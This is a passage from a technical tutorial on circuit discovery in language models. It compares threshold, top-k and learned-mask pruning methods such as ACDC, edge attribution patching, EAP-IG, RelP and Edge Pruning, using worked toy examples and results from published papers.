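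| Path search with ablation | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Path search with counterfactuals | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Patching single edges | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

On GPT-2 small, the counterfactual version did far better than ablation. Brunello and colleagues had expected this, because the benchmark also replaces discarded edges with counterfactual values. Ablation also selects parts that support the answer but work the same way on the original and counterfactual inputs, and these parts make no difference in the evaluation.

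A CPR of 2.24 means the circuits scored more than twice as high as the full model on the metric, which is not a sign of faithfulness. The same circuits can't also have a CMD of 0.02, so the two scores presumably come from different selections of edges.

The path search did about as well on GPT-2 small as patching single edges, but the benchmark can hardly show a benefit from isolating paths. It accepts only scores for edges, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all paths through it. An edge on ten paths scoring 0.02 each therefore outranks an edge on a single path scoring 0.15.

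On Qwen-2.5, both versions performed about as well as random edges. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few edges because, in a deeper model, it keeps meeting the same edges on different paths and proposes few new ones. They suggest lowering the threshold, but that could require much more computation, since the number of paths found on GPT-2 small, and with it the computation, grew exponentially as they lowered the threshold. They consider the current implementation unsuitable for much larger models. Depth may not fully explain the result on Qwen-2.5, though, since the CMD of single-edge patching also rose from 0.02 to 0.49.

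### A share of the output

A fixed value such as 0.01 is strict if the metric is 0.5 and lenient if it is 50. Arora and colleagues avoid this by tying the threshold to the output. When they traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they kept neuron v if

score(v) ≥ 0.005 × m

where m is the sum of the five highest logits and the score comes from RelP, the attribution method that needs one backward pass. This left 257 neurons.

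Each of the 257 neurons has at least 0.5% of the output, which adds up to at least 128.5%, so their shares must overlap or offset negative scores elsewhere. A signal that passes through three neurons in a row counts in full for each of them. A 0.5% threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that the discarded neurons contribute little in total.

The condition also keeps only positive scores, so it discards a neuron that lowers the five logits by a large amount, even if suppressing that neuron would change the answer.

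The choice of m also matters. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. But it raises m by 50 and the threshold by 0.25, while the neurons' scores stay the same. Using a logit difference as m avoids this problem, but makes the threshold very small when the model is undecided. The threshold would be 0.015 for a difference of 3 and 0.0005 for a difference of 0.1, so far more neurons would pass when the behaviour is weakest.

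Besides applying the threshold, Arora and colleagues excluded the 12 neurons common to all their circuits, and their published diagram shows only the 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They admit that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their interventions on the 23 don't show what the other 234 do, or whether some of them belong to a different route from Dallas to Austin.

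### Cumulative influence

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrives at its next word on one prompt. They replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. The nodes are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge is the activation of the earlier feature times its linear effect on the later one, with attention patterns frozen. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

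Instead of setting a minimum score, Ameisen and colleagues keep the highest-ranked nodes until these account for a set share of the total influence:

1. Replace each edge weight by its absolute value, and divide it by the sum of the weights entering the same node. The weights entering any node now add up to 1. Call the resulting table P.
2. Add up the paths of all lengths with the same matrix sum as before, (I − P)⁻¹ − I.
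3. Read off each node's influence on the output tokens, and weight these by their probabilities.
4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep them as long as the running total is at most 80%.
5. In the remaining graph, compute the influences again. Score each edge by its weight in P times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges until they account for 98%.

On the four-neuron network, the edges into the output carry 1 from the input, 2 from A, −2 from B, 3 from C and 2 from D. The absolute values add up to 10, so C has an influence of 0.3 and D has 0.2. A has a direct influence of 0.2. It also supplies four sevenths of what enters C and two sevenths of what enters D, so its total influence is 0.2 + 0.3 × 4/7 + 0.2 × 2/7 = 0.43. The same calculation gives 0.40 for B.

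If we rank only the neurons, A and B make up 62% of the total influence. Adding C would bring it to 85%, above the 80% threshold, so only A and B stay. The rule favours early nodes because their influence includes everything that later nodes pass on. For the same reason, keeping 80% of the influence does not mean keeping 80% of the output.

D ranks last, even though the strongest path runs through it. The absolute values in the first step prevent positive and negative paths from cancelling in the matrix sum, but D's inputs have already mostly cancelled in its activation. Neuron s, with inputs of +0.5 and −0.45, would have the same problem. It passes on only 0.05, which the method divides between the two inputs as 0.026 and 0.024.

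### What pruning removes from an attribution graph

The default settings reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, and say that they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graphs small enough to interpret. They illustrate the trade-off on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

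| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, rather than from error terms and pruned nodes. A higher score is better. This is different from the completeness of a circuit. The score describes the transcoder's version of the model, so a graph with a score of 0.87 could still be wrong about the original model.

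Some evidence supports ranking features by influence. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured the change in the model's predictions. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between one's influence on the other and its measured effect was 0.72. That is good enough to find promising features, but some features below the threshold will have larger effects than some above it.

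The graph also omits any feature that is inactive on the prompt, whatever the threshold, even if that inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features that make the model decline to answer. When the model answers a question about a famous athlete, the suppressed features have an activation of 0 and so no outgoing edges. Ameisen and colleagues found these suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

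For long prompts, pruning can also take place while the graph is being built. The search computes the incoming edges of the most influential nodes first, counts unexplored nodes as errors, and stops at a target number of nodes. This requires fewer backward passes, but early estimates of influence then determine which parts of the graph the search explores. Readers can try other settings with circuit-tracer, an open-source package described in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. It computes such graphs for models with trained transcoders and allows interventions on their features.

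### Many small effects

Cancellation can make a threshold discard a strong path because its stub looks weak. A threshold can also fail without cancellation, when an effect is spread over many weak paths. Suppose a metric of 3 comes from one path worth 2 and 1,000 paths worth 0.001 each. A cut at 0.01 keeps the strong path and removes all the others. The resulting diagram is simple but omits a third of the effect, even though each removed path was negligible on its own.

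A relative cut at 0.5% of the metric, which is 0.015 here, gives the same result. An edge-by-edge search with a cut at 0.01 would too if each weak path had its own edge, since removing each edge would change the metric by only 0.001. The backward path search can also go wrong if the 1,000 weak paths share a last neuron. Their stub is worth 1 and easily passes, but each extension of it is worth only 0.001, so the search discards them all.

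A cumulative threshold protects against this. To reach 80% of the metric, or 2.4, it must keep the strong path and 400 of the weak ones. Which 400 it keeps is arbitrary, because the weak paths are all equally strong, and nobody could make sense of a diagram with 401 paths. But the diagram's size at least shows that the effect is spread out.

ACDC's threshold limits the damage of each step and not the total. At 0.00398, Conmy and colleagues removed 32,480 edges, so the condition alone would have allowed the divergence to reach about 129, which is no guarantee at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* prints the condition differently, without subtracting the current divergence:

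KL(G, H without the edge) < τ

Under this version, the finished circuit can't be further than τ from the full model. However, removing edges the search visits early can use up all of τ, so the result depends even more on the order in which the search visits edges. Anyone who reports an ACDC threshold should therefore say which condition they used.

To find out how much a threshold has discarded, one can subtract the summed scores of the kept paths from the total for all paths, which the matrix sum over paths gives without listing each path. This works only for additive scores. For interventions, one can instead ablate all the discarded parts together and measure the metric once. In the example, the metric would fall from 3 to 2.

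### Choosing a value

No threshold is right for every task. Conmy and colleagues show examples with thresholds from 0.004 to 0.56, and on a single task they got 34 edges with one threshold and 258 with another. Researchers usually sweep the threshold, running the search at a series of values that increase by a constant factor, and plot each circuit's error against its size.

The error should be measured on prompts that the search did not use. A low threshold can keep edges that happen to help on the 50 sentences used in the search, and the larger circuit will always look better on those sentences. If the sweep is also used to choose the threshold, the final score needs a third set of prompts, because the best-scoring threshold tends to have benefited from luck on the prompts used to compare thresholds.

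A good threshold lies near the bend in the curve, beyond which additional units or edges improve the circuit much less. In Anthropic's acronym example, going from 27 to 55 nodes raises the completeness score by about 0.004 per node, going from 55 to 137 raises it by 0.0016 per node, and going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.0004 per node. The gain per node falls most sharply, in relative terms, after 137 nodes, which suggests a threshold of 0.9. The default of 0.8 gives a graph that is easier to read but lowers the score by 0.13. On the Python task, going from 34 to 258 edges reduces the divergence by 0.004 per edge, while restoring all the remaining edges reduces it by 0.0003 per edge. The bend could lie anywhere around 258 edges, since three points are too few to locate it.

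The appearance of a bend can also depend on the axes, since a curve that looks bent on a linear axis may look straight on a logarithmic one. It is safer to compare the gains per unit directly. If they decline smoothly, the circuit may have no natural size, and it is more honest to report the whole curve.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) carefully checked their pruned circuits. They trained ten-layer transformers to give a requested digit of a number in another base, such as the ones digit of 255 in base 16, which is 15. A backward search kept the attention routes whose removal lowered accuracy on validation examples. On separate test examples, the resulting circuits reached 93.4% accuracy with a fifth of the candidate edges, compared with 99.83% for the full models, which means the circuits made almost 40 times as many errors.

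Darade and Thorat's main claim about the circuit was that the number, the base and the digit position travel along mostly separate routes and meet only near the output. To check that this didn't depend on one threshold, they repeated the search with nine settings in each of three trained models. Of the 27 searches, 21 found all 17 connections shared by the three original circuits. No connection that would have contradicted the claim appeared consistently. One link between the number and the base appeared, but only in one model at the loosest setting.

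## Scoring every unit and keeping the top k

Top-k selection scores every unit or edge in the full model, keeps the k highest, and then removes any that are left disconnected. It fixes the size of the circuit, whereas a threshold fixes the minimum score and lets the size vary. For a single ranking, the two rules are interchangeable, since every k corresponds to a threshold just below the kth score. They differ when a search covers several prompts or tasks, because top-k selection keeps k units for each one, whether it needs 20 or 2,000.

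All the scores come from the full model, so the result, unlike ACDC's, doesn't depend on the order in which units are visited. But the scores don't change as units are removed, so the ranking can't account for which other units are in the circuit.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every unit. At a hundred runs per second, the neurons of GPT-2 small would take about six minutes per prompt and those of Llama 3.1 8B more than an hour, for a single token position. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let a be neuron A's activation on the original input, a′ its activation on the counterfactual input, and m(a) the metric as a function of that activation alone. For a small change,

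m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

so the drop in the metric caused by patching is

m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

The right side is the attribution score. A positive score means the unit supports the correct answer. In the earlier example, A's activation was 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.4 on "The parent", and patching lowered the metric from 3 to 1, a drop of 2. If the gradient at 2.0 is 1.25, the estimate is (2.0 − 0.4) × 1.25 = 2, which matches the true drop. If the metric has levelled off and the gradient is only 0.1, the estimate is 0.16, although the true drop is still 2.

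One forward pass on the counterfactual input gives every a′, one forward pass on the original input gives every a, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The search therefore takes three passes per pair of prompts, however many units there are.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the version for edges, edge attribution patching, which they credit to Neel Nanda:

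score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

Here z_u and z′_u are unit u's output vectors on the two inputs, and the dot denotes the dot product with the gradient. Since v's input is a sum, replacing u's term shifts it by exactly z′_u − z_u. Only the estimate of that shift's effect on the metric is approximate. The same three passes are enough to score all 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues count between the heads and blocks of GPT-2 small.

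The method can't use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the full model and itself is 0, its lowest possible value, so the gradient at the original input is 0 and every edge gets a score of 0.

### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna and colleagues address the flat-gradient problem by averaging over several inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings e of the original prompt with the embeddings e′ of the counterfactual prompt:

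score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/n) Σᵢ ∂m/∂(input of v), computed at e′ + (i/n)(e − e′)

Blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because the model's predictions on them differ from those on the original prompt. The search usually uses n = 5 steps, so it takes roughly five times as long as with one step. Integrated gradients normally needs at least 20 steps, but three would have been enough on the tasks that Hanna and colleagues checked. They suggest this may be because the two prompts are much closer to each other than a real input is to a blank one, or because a good circuit doesn't require an accurate integral.

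The second explanation has some support. A simpler score that averages only the gradients at the two ends did about as well on five of six tasks. EAP-IG's errors in estimating the effect of patching were also about as large as those of plain attribution patching. Its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the ranking from real patching, but it was better at identifying the top 50 or so, which matter most when a method discards everything below kth place.

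Even perfect estimates would not guarantee a good circuit, because patching one edge at a time doesn't measure how edges work together. When GPT-2 small had to choose between two names, circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while both gradient methods, using the logit difference, levelled off at 0.6. But on a task that asks for a thing's category, such as gems for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence did better than real patching.

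Arora and colleagues point out a flaw in the EAP-IG formula. It averages the gradients and then multiplies by the total change in activation, although the activation may change unevenly along the integration path. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps and stays constant in the second, and the gradients are 2 and 0. Conductance multiplies the two quantities at each step and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. The two methods agree if the activation changes at a steady rate.

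Marks and colleagues' version scales the activations rather than the embeddings. It has to treat each layer separately, so it needs more compute as depth increases. Hanna and colleagues found that it did about as well as their own version.

### An adaptive integration path

A straight integration path can still spend many of its steps in flat regions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one edge in GPT-2 small and found gradients close to 0 in the first and last fifths of the path. Their alternative chooses each step using the model's own gradient. Let G(γ) be the model's output when the activation has the value γ, and x′ the activation's value on the counterfactual input. Starting from the original value, the method repeats

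g = gradient of ‖G(γ) − G(x′)‖² with respect to γ

γ ← γ − g / ‖g‖

and then averages the gradient of the metric over the points it has visited. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the output closer to the counterfactual one.

| GPT-2 small, 2.5% of edges kept | Faithfulness, choosing a name | Time (s) | Faithfulness, comparing years | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 | 96.3% | 11.7 |
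| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 | 97.6% | 44.3 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 | 99.8% | 210.7 |

The gain on the name task is large, but the method takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG, partly because it needs an extra forward and backward pass to construct each point.

The printed procedure has some gaps. Every step has length 1, whatever the distance between the two activations, so five steps may not end at the counterfactual value, where the path is defined to end. The gradient g also contains the derivative of the model's output, so it is zero wherever the output is flat, and the method then has no direction to follow. Where the output is nearly flat, dividing by ‖g‖ turns a tiny and possibly noisy gradient into a full step. Zhang and colleagues report that using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness, which they attribute to unstable gradient directions near the counterfactual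 end.

### RelP

RelP avoids the need for several steps by changing how the backward pass treats the model's nonlinear parts. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a network's output backwards over its inputs. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass holds certain quantities fixed:

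| Part of the model | What it computes | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by its overall size | Holds the size fixed |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | x times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x | Holds the factor fixed |
| Attention | A weighted sum of values from other positions | Holds the weights fixed |
| Gated MLP | The product of two functions of x | Halves the gradient |

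For example, SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at x = −1.28. The slope there is 0, so the input times the ordinary gradient is 0. The sigmoid factor is about 0.22, and holding it fixed gives −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, which is the whole output.

With these parts fixed and no gated products, the model is linear for the given input. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so one backward pass gives the same result as averaging gradients over ten points.

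Gated MLPs need the extra rule because a product isn't linear. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, its output is 6. The gradient is 3 for the input 2 and 2 for the input 3, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives two scores of 6, which total 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. Without this rule, a path's score would double at every gated block, so ten blocks would multiply it by about a thousand.

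The exact total depends on a baseline of 0. With a counterfactual baseline, the fixed quantities would also change, and the half rule can make the estimate worse. For example, if the counterfactual replaces the 2 with 0 and changes nothing else, the product falls by 6. The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, but the half rule predicts a fall of 3.

RelP approximates activation patching much better than attribution patching, which uses plain gradients, in some parts of the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for the name task in eight models. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. The researchers summed the scores over the coordinates of each output vector before computing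 the correlations, so the 0.956 is weak evidence that RelP ranks individual neurons correctly. Anyone applying RelP to a new architecture also has to choose suitable rules for its layers.

### From top neurons to top edges

Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP and found that the top 200 or so were enough for a nearly perfect circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. On similar sentences in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, but about 100 SAE features to explain most of it. The difference in neuron counts may be partly due to the model and partly due to the definition of a neuron, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used Marks and colleagues' broader definition.

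Arora and colleagues next ranked edges. The model has too many edges to score them all, so they started from the top 1,000 neurons, which can form at most 1,000 × 999 / 2, or about 5 × 10⁵, edges. An edge's weight, which they call its flow, is the share of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier neuron, multiplied by the later neuron's score. For example, if a neuron has a score of 0.8 and an activation of 4, of which 1 comes from a certain source, the flow from that source is 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2.

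About 10⁵ edges were enough for over 80% faithfulness. The paper gives this as 10% of the candidate edges, but by its own count there are at most 5 × 10⁵ candidates, so the share is at least 20%. Either way, the connections are much less sparse than the neurons. With 10⁵ edges between 1,000 neurons, each neuron has about 100 incoming edges on average, so even a small set of neurons can be connected by many paths.

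The scores have to distinguish direct from total effects. In the linear four-neuron network, raising B by 1 raises the output by 1 along the direct edge, but it also raises C by 1 and D by 2. The weights from C and D to the output are 1 and −2, so B's total effect is 1 + (1 × 1) + (2 × −2) = −2. If the edge B → output were given this total effect as its weight, a path search would count the routes through C and D twice, once in this edge and once in their own edges.

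An ordinary gradient gives one neuron's total effect on another. To get the direct effect, which passes through no other neuron, Arora and colleagues block the gradient at every MLP block between the two. The direct effect may still pass through attention heads, which have no nodes of their own in this graph. At equal size, circuits built from direct effects were more faithful than those built from total effects, whether the total effects were computed with RelP or integrated gradients.

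### Repairing the circuit

High-scoring edges don't always connect to each other. Here are the edge scores for the four-neuron network with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. For example, B has the value −2 and its edge to D has a weight of 2, so D receives −4 from B. D's edge to the output has a weight of −2, so the edge from B to D scores 8.

| | A | B | C | D | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
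| input | 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| A | | | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| B | | | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| C | | | | | 3 |
| D | | | | | 2 |

The five edges with the largest absolute scores are B → D, input → B, A → C, A → D and C → output. They don't connect the input to the output, because among them D has no outgoing edge and A has no incoming edge. The standard repair, which Hanna and colleagues use, repeatedly removes units that lack incoming or outgoing edges until no such units remain. Here it removes the whole circuit.

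Six candidates tie for the sixth edge, each with an absolute score of 2. Adding D → output completes the path through B and D, which contributes 8. Adding input → A instead completes the path through A and C, which contributes 4. Adding A → output again leaves an empty circuit. So an arbitrary choice among equal scores decides which path, if any, the search reports. Such ties are easy to detect by comparing the scores just above and just below the cut.

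The same thing happens in real models. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, repair removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits that plain attribution patching found. It left 807 edges of the 1,000-edge circuit, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. The missing connection was often the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which attribution patching scored too low.

Repair doesn't change how the circuit performs under counterfactual ablation. A unit without incoming edges receives only counterfactual values, so it already behaves as if it were outside the circuit. Some of the k edges were therefore useless, so comparisons of circuits should report their size after repair.

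Hanna and colleagues avoid some of this waste with a greedy search:

1. Start with only the output.
2. Among all edges that lead into the current circuit, add the one with the highest absolute score, along with the unit it comes from.
3. Repeat until the circuit has k edges.

Every unit now has a route to the output, but some may still lack a route from the input. In the four-neuron network, the search first takes C → output and then A → C. Five edges then tie for the third pick with an absolute score of 2, and only input → A would complete a path. If the search started from the input instead, some units might lack a route to the output. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best connected circuit exactly is NP-hard.

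One can nevertheless hand the problem to a general solver. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition entry that replaces greedy selection with integer linear programming, which optimises a sum under linear constraints when the variables must be whole numbers. A simple formulation gives each edge e a variable xₑ that is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise:

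maximise Σₑ |score(e)| × xₑ, with Σₑ xₑ = k

Two constraints require that if the circuit has an edge entering a unit, it also has one leaving that unit, and vice versa, except at the input and output. With k = 3, the solution for the four-neuron network is the path through B and D, whose edge scores total 4 + 8 + 2 = 14, compared with 9 for the path through A and C. The solver handles one variable per edge, which is feasible for 32,491 edges but hardly for the 6 × 10⁸ between the neurons of GPT-2 small.

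### Signed and absolute ranking

Ranking edges by signed score keeps those that support the right answer most strongly, while ranking by absolute score also keeps edges that push against it. In the four-neuron network, a circuit made of the nine edges with positive scores outputs 16, while the full network outputs 6, because the circuit contains all the positive paths and none of the negative ones. The circuit does well if a higher score counts as better, but it describes the network poorly.

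Hanna and colleagues rank units by the absolute value of their scores to keep those that matter because they lower the metric, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. They accept that a signed ranking, which would discard these units, would produce circuits that perform the task better.

Zhang and colleagues see a disadvantage in absolute ranking. They sometimes found that a larger circuit was less faithful than a smaller one, and suggest that the extra edges may encode noise or harm performance. Extra edges can have these effects, but an edge that the full model also uses still belongs in the circuit.

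The competition entry described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* combines the two rankings. It reserves a fixed share of the places for the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute value. With 100 places and a share of 60%, it would take the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. This reportedly improved faithfulness, but it adds another setting to choose and report.

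An edge's scores can cancel when averaged if their sign varies between prompts or token positions, and neither an absolute nor a signed ranking corrects for this. If the average is 0, an absolute ranking puts the edge last, and a signed ranking puts it below every edge with a positive average. Taking the absolute value of each score before averaging would keep the edge, but would also raise the scores of edges that are merely noisy.

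### Keeping the k best partial paths

The same selection can apply to paths. At each layer, a beam search extends its k partial paths in every possible way, scores the results, and keeps the best k. With k = 1, it is a greedy search for a single path. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used a greedy search over transcoder features.

Suppose the search works backwards from the output and each path has exactly one neuron per layer. Each of the k partial paths has d possible extensions, so each step compares at most k × d candidates, and the whole search compares about k × d × L. For k = 100, that is 3.7 million candidates in GPT-2 small, which has 10⁴¹ possible paths, and 46 million in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 10¹³³. If paths may skip layers, a partial path can continue to any earlier layer, and the search compares at most about k × d ×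 L²/2 candidates, or roughly 700 million for Llama.

The search time depends on how the score is computed. One backward pass from the earliest neuron of a partial path gives the weights of all its possible extensions. A gradient-based search therefore needs only about k × L passes, which is 1,200 for GPT-2 small and 3,200 for Llama. If every candidate requires its own intervention, the search needs k × d × L runs. At a hundred runs per second, searching one position in one prompt would take about ten hours for GPT-2 small and more than five days for Llama.

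On the four-neuron network, the partial paths that end at the output have scores of 3 from C, 2 from A, 2 from D, −2 from B and 1 from the input. With k = 1, the search keeps C and ends with the path through A and C, which contributes 4. With k = 2, it keeps C and one of the three neurons whose absolute scores tie at 2, so it finds the strongest path only if it chooses D. With k = 4, it keeps all four neurons and always finds the strongest path.

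A wider beam makes the search less likely to discard a good path early, but no k below the full number of candidates guarantees that it won't. The beam may also fill with nearly identical paths. If one late neuron has 100 strong inputs, its extensions can fill a beam of 100 and exclude every path that ends with another neuron. Limiting how many partial paths can share a neuron would prevent this.

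When the edge weights are fixed and fit in memory, dynamic programming finds the strongest path exactly, so beam search is unnecessary. Storing the k most positive and k most negative products at each unit extends this method to the k strongest paths. Beam search is useful for scores that can't be written as products of edge weights, such as those from interventions or averages over an integration path.

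*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* describes a related search that keeps a set of attention heads at each stage rather than a list of paths. The search splits each head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, then follows the deviation forward to the current targets. A head's relevance to a target is the size of the part of the target's value that comes from the deviation, divided by the size of the rest. The search adds the top 1% to 10% of heads to the circuit, makes them the next targets, and continues towards the input.

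This relevance score ignores signs, which helps the search find heads that push against the right answer. An optional clean-up step then removes any head if performance improves without it, which could discard those same heads. The search also scores total rather than direct effects, so its stages don't show which head feeds which.

### Units that depend on each other

A fixed k can split up units that work only together. Suppose the metric is 2ab + 3c + d, and each of the four units is 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one. Attribution patching gives c a score of 3, a and b scores of 2 each, and d a score of 1. With k = 2, the search keeps c and either a or b, and the circuit's metric is 3 because a and b contribute nothing without each other. Keeping c and d would give 4. With k = 3, the circuit contains a, b and c, and its metric is 5. A plot of faithfulness against k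 would be flat and then jump, which is a useful sign of units that work only together.

Units that can replace each other cause the opposite problem. If the output is the larger of a and b, as in the earlier example, and a is slightly larger, the gradient is nonzero for a and zero for b. The search may therefore discard b, even though b could replace a.

### Circuits of different sizes

Different tasks and prompts also need circuits of different sizes. Hanna and colleagues used 200 edges for continuing a number sequence in GPT-2 small and 300 for naming a country's capital, while the category task took 2,000 edges to reach full faithfulness. Setting k = 300 for every task would add about 100 unnecessary edges to the number-sequence circuit and remove most of the edges the category circuit needs. Differences between the two circuits would then partly result from the choice of k.

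They handled this by trying sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if necessary. To compare tasks, they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. This finds k by search instead of assuming it, but requires evaluating many circuits. In models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, computing faithfulness took longer than any other step, including scoring all the edges.

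## Learning which units to keep

Top-k selection scores each unit while the rest of the model is intact, so it doesn't measure how units depend on each other. A mask search selects units or edges together. It gives each one a number between 0 and 1, called its mask, and uses gradient descent to adjust the masks until a small circuit reproduces the model's output. The search needs only one mask per unit or edge, so it never has to list paths.

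### The loss

The search minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = D(full model, circuit) + λ × (number of units or edges kept)

D is the distance between the two outputs, usually the KL divergence averaged over many prompts, and λ is the penalty for each part kept.

Take the earlier example in which the metric is 2ab + 3c + d and all four units are 1, so the full model scores 6. Let D be the squared difference from 6. The best circuit then depends on the price:

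| Price λ | Best circuit | Its metric |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | a, b, c, d | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | a, b, c | 5 |
| 3 to 5 | c, d | 4 |
| 5 to 27 | c | 3 |

None of these circuits contains a without b, whereas top-k selection with k = 2 kept c and only one of the pair. Raising the penalty can add units to the circuit as well as remove them. Unit d is absent at a penalty of 2 but present at a penalty of 4.

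Gradient descent may also miss the best circuit. If a's mask reaches 0, b no longer affects the metric, so the sparsity penalty pushes b's mask to 0 as well. After that, neither mask receives a gradient that would raise it.

### Gradients for a yes-or-no choice

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of kept units, because this is a whole number that doesn't change when a mask changes slightly. Penalizing the sum of the masks would provide a usable gradient, but many masks might then settle at values like 0.4, which neither keep a unit nor discard it.

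The usual solution is to make the masks random during training. The hard concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues developed for making networks sparse, draws a new value for each mask at every step:

u = a random number between 0 and 1

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here z is the mask, σ is the sigmoid function, β is a constant of about 2/3, and log α is the number that the search learns. The last line stretches s a little beyond 0 and 1 and cuts off the excess, so that many draws are exactly 0 or exactly 1:

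| log α | Mask is exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% |

The probability that a mask is above 0 is σ(log α + 1.6), which changes smoothly with log α. The search penalizes the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of parts it keeps.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead learn a number between −1 and 1 for each unit, and a step function turns it into a mask of exactly 0 or 1. The true gradient of a step is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass substitutes the slope of a sigmoid, a variant of the straight-through estimator. The substitute gradient is biased, but each unit is always either fully kept or fully removed during the search.

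### Mixing two inputs

A mask also needs a rule for what a partly removed edge carries. Bhaskar and colleagues mix the sender's output on the original prompt, y, with its output on the counterfactual prompt, ỹ:

input of unit i = Σⱼ (zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ)

In the earlier example, neuron A has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.4 on "The parent". If the edge A → C has a mask of 0.25, C receives 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.8 from A.

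Differentiating the formula shows how a mask search relates to attribution patching. The gradient of the loss with respect to an edge's mask is

(yⱼ − ỹⱼ) · ∂loss/∂(input of i)

which has the same form as the edge attribution score. Attribution patching computes this score once, in the full model. A mask search computes it again at every step, in the partial circuit it has reached, so an edge can gain or lose importance as others disappear. The random draws also make KL divergence usable, because some masks are always below 1 and the circuit's output therefore differs from the full model's from the start.

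### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, puts a mask on every edge between attention heads and MLP blocks. On GPT-2 small it works as follows:

1. Run the unchanged model on counterfactual prompts and store the output of every unit.
2. Draw the masks and run the model on the original prompts with mixed inputs.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the full model and a penalty for keeping too many edges, and update log α for every mask.
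4. Repeat for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each, raising the target sparsity (the share of edges to remove) from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500.
5. Round the masks to 0 or 1.

The penalty replaces a fixed price with one that adjusts itself. If s is the current sparsity and t the target, it is

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

and the search trains λ₁ and λ₂ to make the penalty larger while it trains the masks to make it smaller. The price therefore rises for as long as the circuit is too big. Runs tend to stop slightly short of the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues set it as high as 1.1, although no circuit can lose 110% of its edges.

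Reaching high sparsity was difficult with edge masks alone. Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each unit and multiplied it by the masks of the unit's outgoing edges, so that the search could remove all of those edges at once.

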